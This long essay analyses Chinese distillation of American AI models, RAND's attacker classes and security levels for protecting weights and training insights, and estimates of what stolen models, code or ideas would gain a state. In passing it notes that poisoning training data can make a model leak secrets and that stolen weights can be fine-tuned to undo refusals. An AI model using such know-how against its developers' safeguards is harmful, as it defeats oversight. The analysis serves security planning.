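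Lambert estimated how much data was involved in the exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. Olmo 3's developers used 20 billion tokens at the post-training stage that uses such data, so MiniMax and Moonshot had enough to improve a model meaningfully. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. Overall, he doubted that distillation was "a crucial factor" in the companies' post-training.

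The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than 11 times the February total, which weakens the part of this argument that rests on small numbers. On Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's share alone would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But the benefit doesn't grow in proportion to the data. Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into another model, so most of Alibaba's exchanges probably added little beyond the first few million. Lambert also says that a strong teacher's answers sometimes make the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

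Lambert's better argument is that another model's answers can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the rewards for its own attempts at tasks. Generating these attempts takes most of the computing. Distilled examples are useful earlier, to give the student model a start in reasoning or in an unfamiliar field. He therefore expects distillation to matter less as developers do more reinforcement learning.

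This seems right about the answers, but a teacher model can help in other ways. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to develop the environments in which its own models practise, and that Z.AI used it to write tasks and judge outputs. Lambert doubts such uses have had much effect, because the sample counts he knew of were very small and using a model as a judge is messy. The September figures make at least his point about sample counts less convincing.

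Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI offers the most careful estimate of whether distillation could make up for a gap this large. In the R1 experiment, distillation seemed to cut the pretraining computing needed severalfold on GPQA, but more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, although distillation was only part of its recipe. Epoch AI's estimate is a weak guess that distillation reduces the computing needed severalfold, but probably less than tenfold. With a fourfold reduction, for example, a company with a tenth of the computing would still be two and a half times behind.

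That would be a large advantage, but it fits neither side's strongest claims. If Epoch AI is about right, Chinese companies would have needed much more computing to reach the same results without American models, but distillation alone would have got them nowhere near those results. Bessent's claim that companies that distil "can never get ahead of us" also goes too far. Interconnects gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which for a time outperformed the larger Opus model, partly because Anthropic had distilled it so well from Opus.

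An older dispute began after DeepSeek released R1, when OpenAI accused it of taking reasoning traces from OpenAI's models. OpenAI later told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. The agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of the distilled data. During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, some of which would have contained AI-written text.

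Anthropic's counts can't settle this, because the large count dates from July 2026, a year and a half after R1. Even if OpenAI is right, distillation would not account for DeepSeek's own inventions, such as a more efficient form of attention and a widely used reinforcement learning method. Several other companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Distillation may well have made R1 cheaper and quicker to build, but nobody outside the two companies can say by how much.

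Better safeguards may eventually show whether distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. If it is, progress should slow as they take hold. Anthropic, for example, now summarises Claude's reasoning and stops new API accounts from editing the conversation that comes before it. There are early signs of a slowdown at Z.AI, which missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One unnamed source blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Meanwhile, the company released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model and says matches much larger ones.

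Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told VOA that measures against distillation would have an effect first, because they hamper the post-training behind smaller updates. Flagship models depend more on computing for pretraining. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent companies that have less data of their own than the big technology firms. It will be hard to tell who is right, because a slowdown could also come from new US limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, which took effect on 19 November.

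## How well are weights and code protected against a state?

To get a model's weights, or the code and methods behind it, a state has to break into the developer, recruit someone who works there, or find a careless supplier, because it can't rely on distillation. How hard this is depends on defences that outsiders mostly can't inspect.

The usual scale comes from RAND's 2024 study of model weights, which sorts attackers into five classes by *operational capacity* (OC1 to OC5) and defences into five *security levels* (SL1 to SL5). A company at a given security level should probably withstand an attack from the same-numbered class, such as OC3 for SL3. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a matching scale for algorithmic insights (ISL1 to ISL5).

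### Five classes of attacker

Operational capacity covers the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Maximum budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual hackers; skilled groups making a low-priority attempt |
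| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

Attackers in the top two classes also have advantages that money can't easily buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. OC5 specialists have skills years ahead of anything publicly known.

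The classes describe individual operations rather than the organisations behind them. North Korean hackers who send the same fake job offer to thousands of programmers are making roughly an OC2 effort against each one, even though a state employs them. The same state could spend far more on attacking one company.

North Korea probably couldn't carry out operations at the top of the scale, though. RAND cites a 2015 news report that put the country's alleged cyber budget at about $400 million to $800 million a year. An OC5 operation at the maximum budget would use up more than a year of that spending. China is less constrained. A former FBI director implied that it had more than 175,000 hackers, so an operation that needed 1,000 would occupy less than 1% of them.

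The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A leading AI developer should therefore expect OC4 attacks. Its risk of an OC5 attack depends on how badly a government wants its models.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. The other five cover weaknesses specific to AI, access to hard-to-reach data or networks, physical intrusion, supply chains, and the use of people as sources (human intelligence). The methods range from a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device to a military takeover of the building.

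Experts helped score how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is for one operation against an average technology company with only basic defences. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remain.

A low score offers only limited reassurance, because states can try repeatedly. If ten independent operations each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

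Eight of the attack vectors are probably infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against these. It also can't make up for a gap in one place by spending more elsewhere. Excellent encryption on the main servers doesn't protect a second copy of the weights left on a poorly guarded machine.

### What each security level adds

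RAND assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level (SL) whose corresponding attackers could use the route the measure blocks. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 has also taken every measure in SL1 to SL3.

SL1 consists mostly of things a company can buy, such as multi-factor login, commercial security software and space in a professionally run data centre. At SL2, the company applies good practice everywhere and looks for blind spots. It keeps the weights only on servers, not laptops, and has outsiders review its security. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks.

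SL3 is designed for an attacker who may already be inside or may control an employee's computer, so even authorised staff can't read the weights directly. They work through software that lets them run or train the model but makes copying it difficult. In RAND's example, only 20 people can make copies. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and an insider-threat programme watches for warning signs. A US Defense Department report found that in almost 40% of cases where courts convicted employees of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest.

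SL3 also requires two independent security layers, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight, because states may know about many software flaws that nobody else has found.

At SL4, companies no longer rely on software alone for the most critical protections. They keep the weights in physically separate setups and use hardware to limit how much data can leave. They also use confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip decrypts the weights and runs only approved code. The experts overwhelmingly favoured this technique, but in 2024 it was not yet ready for routine use on AI chips. The security team grows to about 100 people, including at least ten with hands-on experience of state-level hacking.

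SL5 would require a company to operate very differently. The weights would stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when the model is serving users. Armed guards would protect the site, nobody would work on the system alone, and inspectors would regularly check equipment for drill holes and swapped cables. The company would write its own software or get it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community.

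Serving customers is the hardest part, because a model that answers questions over the internet can't be fully disconnected from it. RAND proposes a new device, based on the tamper-resistant hardware that some organisations use for their most valuable encryption keys, that would run and fine-tune the model but have no way of outputting the weights. RAND knew of no such device for AI in 2024, and concluded that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It defines SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

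### Making the file slow to steal

Limits on outgoing data take advantage of the size of the weights. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so copying it at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes about 2.2 hours. An attacker could do that in one evening, after the security staff went home. If the company lets only ten gigabytes out per day, the same theft takes 100 days.

However, a thief may not need the whole file. If each weight takes up one byte, storing it in four bits halves the file, and the model still works fairly well. Many large models also consist of specialised parts, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would shrink one terabyte to 125 gigabytes. RAND therefore advises companies to set their limits as though the file were at least ten times smaller than it is.

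| Limit on outgoing data | Full file, 1 terabyte | Reduced copy, 100 gigabytes | One page of text, 3 kilobytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | Under a second |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 10 days | Under a second |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's SL5 example) | 20 months | 2 months | Under a second, once approved |
| 50 gigabytes a year (RAND's SL4 example, 5% of the full file) | 20 years | 2 years | 2 seconds |
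| 400 kilobytes an hour (RAND's SL3 example, for one type of access) | 285 years | 29 years | 27 seconds |

The limit for SL5 is looser than the one for SL4 because it is only a backstop in case human reviewers make a mistake. At SL5, data rarely leaves the isolated network, and several people must review and approve any that does. SL3 has the tightest limit in the table, but it covers only researchers who run their own programs on the weights, and other connections have no such cap.

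One of RAND's suggestions for SL3 is a quota that would let each approved researcher take out one gigabyte a month, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. This is a good defence against an insider, because a single dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte. It is a much poorer defence against a state that has taken over the network, because a hacker who controlled all 50 accounts could remove a terabyte in 20 months, or the reduced copy in two.

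A limit on outbound data only slows a theft, so someone still has to notice it. Google took 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads. In that time, a thief taking ten gigabytes a day could have copied a one-terabyte model more than five times.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought these limits were extremely useful and would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups may be partly right, because the effect depends on the machine. A server that produces 1,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out about 126 gigabytes of text a year. Before any compression, that is two and a half times the limit in the SL4 example, or 25 times the limit if the company sets it for a file a tenth of the size. A limit this strict would be hard to apply to a busy commercial service. It makes more sense for research machines,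 whose users mostly need short results.

No plausible limit would stop a valuable idea that fits on one page.

### Keeping ideas in compartments

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore protect insights mainly through compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that no one person or computer has all of it. Their levels for insights build on the ones for weights, but a company can aim for a different level on each scale, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

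The study's fictional data researcher asked a colleague about a training recipe and received the whole recipe in a chat channel. The study then describes how her request would go at each level. At ISL1, she needs a secure login to reach the recipe, but anyone in the company can log in and read it. At ISL2, she asks her manager, and the head of the other team sends a summary that answers her question.

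At ISL3, the teams belong to formal compartments with codewords that reveal nothing about their work. Someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary without the sensitive details and sends it through a monitored channel. The system raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged anything. At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys. Two people must approve the transfer, and the researcher's copy carries a unique mark that would identify it if it leaked.

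At ISL5, she doesn't even know who works on the recipe. Two researchers prepare the summary inside a shielded building, a security officer checks it, and staff hand it over on a physical storage device.

An attacker who took over the researcher's computer would get the complete recipe at ISL1, but only a summary at ISL2 and above. At ISL5, a spy who wanted everything would have to recruit someone in each compartment or break into each one separately. Compartments would also limit the damage from a planted employee, such as a North Korean worker with a false identity. They would protect much less against a senior researcher who already knows the recipe and decides to pass it on.

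Neither scale is designed specifically for source code. RAND's weights study left it out, and the insight levels cover it only where it contains valuable techniques. But some of their measures would protect code more generally. At ISL3, for instance, companies pin outside software to exact versions and audit it. OpenAI's signing workflow had not pinned the version of one of its components when it downloaded the malicious Axios release.

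### The human routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 attack vectors against insights, 38 of them from the earlier framework. The six new ones are surveillance from outside, surveillance from inside, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing out information in conversation, former employees, and poisoning training data so that the model later leaks secrets. Most of these six would be useless for directly stealing a terabyte of weights, but they work well for stealing an idea that can be explained in two minutes.

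The experts rated human intelligence operations as highly feasible for attackers of every class and consistently gave them the highest priority. Several other routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and poisoned software packages, were also open to every class, even the OC1 amateur with $1,000. These routes require little skill because the victim has already made the mistake.

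Spies can often get information without anyone knowingly betraying the company. Researchers discuss their work at conferences and parties, where a stranger who asks intelligent questions may simply seem interested. Spies can also lie about whom they represent, so an employee's loyalty to their country offers little protection. RAND points out that a recruiter can choose a story to suit the employee's beliefs. Someone who thinks the company is too secretive might help a person posing as a transparency campaigner, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might help a person posing as an opponent of the technology.

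Companies can train employees to recognise such approaches and can limit what each of them knows, but employees who leave still take their knowledge with them.

### Expert judgement, not a test

Both frameworks rest mainly on expert opinion. For the weights study, RAND interviewed 32 people, including six national security officials and 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. It combined their scores into what it calls a conceptual "center of mass", and overruled claims that a type of attack was infeasible when there was evidence that attackers had used it.

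Ten of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' 20 participants attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. Only one of the 20 was an expert in AI research, while three specialised in human intelligence, so the group was better qualified to judge how spies might steal an idea than how badly a research team would suffer if its members couldn't talk to each other. The workshop took place 14 months before publication, which is a long time in this field.

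According to the second study's description of its method, experts answered yes or no to whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A score of 5 would therefore mean that the experts agreed an attack was possible, not that it would nearly always succeed.

The levels are informed estimates. Nobody tested them by having hackers of the matching class attack a company built to each level. The estimates are less certain for the higher levels. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, their views ranged from believing that SL3 would already stop every attacker to believing that nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

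People's backgrounds also affected their answers. In the insights study, some traditional cybersecurity experts doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, but most intelligence experts considered them essential. The intelligence experts may have seen attacks that the others haven't, and they may also be used to employers who worry less about cost.

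### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah, drawing on Reuters, says the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions.

If the rating is right, both companies are at least one level below the security RAND thinks they need against ordinary state operations, and at least two below what it thinks they need against a state's top-priority operations. Below SL3, even a criminal gang or a determined employee might succeed in stealing the weights.

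A rating "just below SL3" is hard to interpret precisely. RAND says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme, so there is no official pass mark. A company might miss SL3 because it lacks one measure or half of them, and it might already have some SL4 protections.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, gave a similar view, telling the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She is a research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to Newmoney's *Financial Times* piece. It isn't clear whether her view is independent of the assessments.

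The most convincing evidence comes from Anthropic, which has little reason to invent a weakness in its own security. According to the Free Press Journal (2026), the company acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic also said that it was investing in stronger safeguards and that no leading developer had reached the required level.

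That last claim would apply to Google, Meta and xAI as well as OpenAI, but Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' systems and benefits from the comparison. The newspaper's ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic.

Companies have also voluntarily committed to strengthening security as their models become more dangerous. In 2024, RAND found that these policies often named the kinds of attacker a model should be safe from but didn't yet include concrete plans for protecting it. Without such a plan or independent testing, outsiders will find it hard to check whether a company can stop those attackers.

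There are some signs of investment in security. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA. This fits RAND's advice that a company needs at least one person with direct experience of state-level hacking for SL3 and at least ten for SL4. New staff are a start, but they can't quickly replace buildings, chips and software that weren't designed to withstand attacks by a state.

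Encryption is another concern because every level depends on it. Two days before the Financial Times report, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah. The NSA and other US officials added in a joint statement that the risk was not immediate and widespread. Companies including Anthropic and OpenAI urged immediate adoption of more advanced encryption.

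The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A state could do the same with an encrypted weights file, although the model might be out of date by the time anyone could decrypt the file. An encrypted description of a training method could stay useful for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues first require encryption designed to withstand quantum computers at ISL4.

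### What the top levels would cost

Security rules would make research harder well before SL5. Researchers often use popular software to find errors in a model or study how it works, and much of it gives them full access to the weights. SL3 doesn't allow that, so companies would have to adapt these tools or run them on isolated computers.

At SL4, a change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so an attacker can't propose and approve one overnight. RAND thinks the most widely used machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because they depend on so much outside code. A company would have to secure them at great expense or write its own. The security team would have the power to block product decisions, even commercially important ones.

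The restrictions for protecting insights intrude more on employees' lives. At ISL4, employees could work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and would have to report certain relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel. At ISL5, they couldn't work on sensitive methods from home at all, and some might have to live on or beside the site. Only people with security clearance from one country could access certain insights. Companies that recruit researchers worldwide could therefore lose some of their best people or have to move them to less important work.

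Neither study measured how much slower research would become. If security reviews stopped a researcher's work for two working days each month, for example, the researcher would lose 24 of about 230 working days a year, or roughly a tenth. The larger loss could be ideas that never occur to anyone, because researchers often make progress by combining work from different teams, and strict compartments are meant to keep that work apart.

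Experts generally agreed that strong security was needed against states and that it would be expensive. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, they disagreed mainly about whether a particular company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the expense.

### Should the government help?

Rosen argues that AI companies need access to the US government's expertise and classified threat assessments. The case for this is strong at the highest levels of security, because a company can't design a defence against an attack method it doesn't know exists. Former intelligence officers can bring skills to a company, but not continuing access to secret information.

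A government can also do things that companies can't easily do themselves, such as vetting employees for security clearance, warning about foreign agents and advising which hardware suppliers to trust. RAND thinks that fully achieving SL5 will probably require help from the national security community.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, would go beyond helping the companies. She told the Financial Times that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A company that slows its research to improve security may lose ground to less careful competitors, while much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on people outside the company. Advice can't change these incentives, but a requirement could. If every American developer had to meet the same standard, none would lose ground to another by complying, though they could still lose ground to foreign companies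 that didn't have to.

The obvious objection is that the government has itself been breached. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the well-funded organisations that have suffered severe breaches. It also says hackers based in China broke into the government's personnel office, affecting tens of millions of records from security-clearance forms. Giving AI researchers security clearances would add their personal details to the kind of database that has already attracted foreign spies. The breaches of US agencies reported in 2026 suggest that the problem continues.

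Government involvement can also create new means of access. One of the 38 attack vectors RAND lists is access approved by a company's own leaders, such as a court-authorised FBI wiretapping tool. Officials who help to protect a model may also want to use it or influence who else can. Some employees and foreign customers would consider such use or influence a security failure in itself.

These objections apply much less to sharing information about threats than to putting officials inside a company. The government could warn developers about current attack methods without seeing their weights or giving their entire staff security clearances, and companies could use the warnings at SL3. Vetting programmes and shielded buildings, however, can take years to set up, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need ISL4 or ISL5 to start planning now.

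## How much would a thief gain?

A state gains the difference between what it can do with stolen files and what it could have done without them. That depends on the chips and engineers it already has, and on how soon it could have downloaded, read about or invented the same thing.

### Running a stolen model

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do its calculations. A common type has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the minimum number is a matter of division:

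number of accelerators ≥ file size ÷ memory per accelerator

To hold a one-terabyte model, a thief needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Manufacturers usually sell these chips in servers of eight. Two servers would hold the model and leave 280 gigabytes for the text it is working on.

The largest closed models may be bigger than this, though their developers don't publish the sizes. Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, assumed four terabytes for December 2025 and eight for December 2026.

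| File | Size | Minimum number of 80-gigabyte accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced copy of a one-terabyte model | 100 gigabytes | 2 |
| A trillion parameters at four bits each | 500 gigabytes | 7 |
| A trillion parameters at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 13 |
| Kimi K3, as downloaded | 1.56 terabytes | 20 |
| Dean's assumption for December 2025 | 4 terabytes | 50 |
| Dean's assumption for December 2026 | 8 terabytes | 100 |

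At an assumed price of $30,000 per accelerator, 16 would cost $480,000 and 100 would cost $3 million. A small state can afford that. The $382 million in cryptocurrency that US officials accuse a North Korean group of stealing in 2023 would cover it many times over. North Korea would find it harder to get restricted chips than to pay for them, but a hundred chips are much easier to smuggle than a hundred thousand. Running an open model of the same size takes the same chips, so a state that already runs one may not need to buy more.

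If the two servers together produce 2,000 tokens a second, they produce about 173 million a day. That would give each of 1,000 hackers and analysts 173,000 tokens a day, or roughly 130,000 words. An intelligence service could do a lot with this. A company serving ten million customers who each use 10,000 tokens a day would need about 580 such pairs of servers, with more than 9,000 accelerators. Better software could reduce that number severalfold, while customers who have a model write programs all day would increase it.

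Training a successor would be much harder. A run that takes 100,000 chips 90 days would take 16 chips more than 1,500 years, even if they were just as fast. A small state with stolen weights could adapt the model to its own purposes, but it would have to steal again to get the next model.

A company that already trains large models would gain more. Besides a finished model, it would get a better form of distillation, because it could use the stolen model as a teacher without resellers, false accounts or limits on the number of questions. It would also see the hidden reasoning traces and the probabilities of all possible answers.

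The thief would escape the filters and monitoring around the service, and could also weaken the safeguards in the model itself. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo some of that with further training. The developer can't repair the stolen copy or switch it off. This matters most for models that developers withhold because of their capabilities, such as Claude Mythos Preview. Stealing an ordinary closed model adds less, because the thief could already run a downloadable model without outside monitoring.

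A thief's advantage doesn't last long, because open models have lagged less than a year behind the best closed ones. If the gap is ten months and the thief copies a one-terabyte model at ten gigabytes a day, the copying takes 100 days, and the stolen model then stays ahead of open models for less than seven months.

### What stolen code is worth

Source code is most useful to someone doing nearly the same work on nearly the same machines. A training program for Google's own chips would need a lot of rewriting before it ran on another company's accelerators. The thief would also need the data the program was written to use, and engineers who can work out why it works as it does. The GPU software designs that Linwei Ding took would have been a better match for his startup.

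If the match is good, the thief mostly saves labour and avoids failed experiments. Settings in the code may record what the owner learned from expensive trial runs, and comments may explain why an engineer abandoned an approach. These parts of the code are algorithmic insights in written form. The rest is ordinary code that a capable company could write itself or partly replace with open software.

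A thief can also use stolen code to plan another theft. Someone who knows how a company builds and releases its software can look for weaknesses in the process, even without knowing anything about AI. A state with few chips might gain more this way than by trying to train a model with the code.

### How many years does an idea save?

An insight that makes training more efficient lets a developer get the same result with less computing, or a better result with the same amount. Public methods also improve, so a developer without the secret can wait for the field to catch up. The length of that wait is a reasonable measure of the secret's value.

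Suppose public methods become g times as efficient each year, and a secret makes training k times as efficient at once. After t years, public methods have improved by a factor of gᵗ. They match the secret when

gᵗ = k

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln k ÷ ln g

The usual source for g is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as finding that the computing language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, or roughly three. The figure is now historical because it predates reasoning models. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, points to faster progress, but with wide uncertainty. The table uses six as a faster rate and two as a slower one.

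In the last two columns, the thief's supply of computing also grows fivefold a year, the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give for computing used to train frontier models. More computing can make up for a missing secret, so the thief has a shorter wait and ln (5g) replaces ln g.

| Public gain per year (g) | Threefold secret, fixed computing | Tenfold secret, fixed computing | Threefold secret, growing computing | Tenfold secret, growing computing |
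|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 years | 3.3 years | 0.5 years | 1.0 years |
| 3 | 1.0 years | 2.1 years | 0.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 6 | 0.6 years | 1.3 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

A stolen idea therefore saves more time for a developer that can't get more chips, such as a Chinese company under US export controls. Any one secret is worth less when public research moves faster.

The formula also applies to smaller improvements. If stolen infrastructure code raised the productive share of a training run from 80% to 90%, the run would be 1.125 times as efficient. This would save less than six weeks with g at three and a fixed amount of computing.

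These estimates assume that the thief has enough computing power and staff to use the secret, and could otherwise have used all public progress. They also assume that the secret works as well with the thief's methods as with the owner's. Any delay in getting the secret to work reduces the time saved. If engineers need six months to get a threefold gain working, and g is six, the thief saves little more than one month.

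The estimates could also be too low. Researchers measure g from the models that companies release, and some of those models may be efficient partly because of unpublished methods. If public methods alone improve more slowly than g, a stolen secret saves more time. A thief might also take several insights at once. Two independent threefold gains combine into a ninefold gain, which saves two years at g = 3, although gains from different techniques often overlap.

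The computing requirement can be heavy even for a company known for low costs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who estimated DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, against the $5.6 million it reported for the final training run of one model. Methods for post-training, or for getting better answers from a finished model, are cheaper to use, and the researchers warn that small teams could apply them to publicly available models. A state that can't train a large model from scratch could therefore still benefit from some stolen insights.

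### What East Germany gained

The formula doesn't measure how well real organisations use what they steal. The best evidence on that comes from the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, whose records of industrial espionage survived the Cold War. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimated that without this spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower. *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), from the American Economic Association, expresses the same result as productivity about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been, and puts the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

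An earlier version, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), explains the method in detail. The Stasi's database listed 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from informants in the West, with the date, source and some keywords for each. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match 151,627 of them to 16 industrial sectors. They then calculated each sector's total factor productivity, or how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital, in both countries. They tested whether sectors that received more stolen information relative to their output over three years saw the productivity gap between the countries narrow more over the next three.

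This pattern could be misleading if the Stasi had sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only variation from informants already active in 1970, and then using the departures of productive informants. Both methods gave larger effects than the main one. They also checked whether the stolen information predicted productivity in 18 other Western countries, which never received it, and found no clear relationship.

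The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The published estimate of the loss without espionage is 13.3%, but the 2017 version's estimate was only about 6% on the same scale. The published article should carry more weight, but an estimate that doubles between versions is sensitive to the researchers' choices.

Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality items. The Stasi rated only 2.8% of the items it assessed as "very valuable". Espionage worked best where East Germany was already close to the West. In the 2017 version, the same amount of information had about three times as much effect in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps as in the next quarter. It had no clear effect in the quarter with the largest gaps. If AI is similar, China would gain far more from a stolen training method than North Korea would.

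Even so, spying didn't turn East Germany into a technological leader. Electronics and computing received by far the most stolen information. In 1986, for instance, the manufacturer Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered material on it in 1988. But West German productivity in the sector was 376% higher than East Germany's in 1972 and 416% higher in 1989. According to the 2017 estimate, the gap would have reached 562% without espionage.

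Theft may also have weakened East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, and an industry may be spending sensibly when it stops reinventing what it can steal, but it could still lose the skills it needs to go beyond what it copied. Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, called espionage "a way to keep up" and said it was not a strategy for becoming a world leader. The historian Kristie Macrakis judged East Germany's high-tech espionage a failure because its secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson call the programme a success because productivity rose overall. Both judgements could be right if catching up and taking the lead require different things.

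*The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, lists reasons for caution about applying the result today: East Germany had a planned economy, faced a trade embargo and used older methods of spying. Another difference is that much of modern AI research is free to read. A Chinese AI company can often find in a published paper the kind of information the Stasi had to steal, so the average stolen document would probably add less now.

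### The owner's loss and the thief's gain

More recent evidence suggests that a theft can badly damage the victim without benefiting the thief equally. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) covers 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against US companies, 80% of which benefited China. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years. Companies that spies had targeted unsuccessfully suffered no such decline, which makes it more likely that the theft caused the losses.

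Over ten years, US exports in the affected industries fell by 40%, but the economists found no evidence that Chinese exporters had gained market share. They are less sure of the industry results, because Chinese exports also rose in industries where the espionage had failed. Export figures also wouldn't show any benefit to China's army or home market.

An AI developer probably wouldn't lose 40% of its revenue. Kao and Tadepalli found the revenue losses concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology can stay important for years. AI developers spend heavily on research and replace their models often. Kao and Tadepalli also studied only cases that became public, which may have been unusually serious.

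### What spying saved the Soviet bomb project

The Soviet atomic bomb project is the most famous case of a state stealing frontier research, but nobody knows exactly how much time the theft saved. The historian David Holloway believes stolen secrets cut "months or even years" from the project, according to a Carnegie Corporation of New York summary of his book. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years.

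The two-year figure seems to fit the forecasts of the time. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 estimate that the Soviet Union would need five years to build a bomb, or until about 1951. The first Soviet test came in August 1949. But the forecasters could have been wrong about Soviet industry or uranium, and the physicist Arthur Compton said in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if it took until 1970. The difference therefore can't be credited to the spies alone.

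Historians have trouble measuring the saving because Soviet scientists didn't entirely trust the stolen information and redid all the work independently, as Wellerstein points out in replies to readers of his blog post *Why spy?* (2015). Spies gave them a reasonably complete understanding of implosion, the method of detonating a plutonium bomb, but most of the effort in building a bomb goes into making the nuclear material. The Soviet Union had some stolen information about that process but had to work out most of it itself.

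In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that the Soviet atomic project involved more than 600,000 people by 1951, including about 200,000 who mined uranium in Eastern Europe. He also cites Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, who said that a hundred tons of uranium oxide Soviet scientists found in Germany saved a year on the first experimental reactor. That uranium may have saved as much time as a good deal of the espionage did. The closest equivalent in AI is accelerator chips, which a thief with a stolen training recipe would still need.

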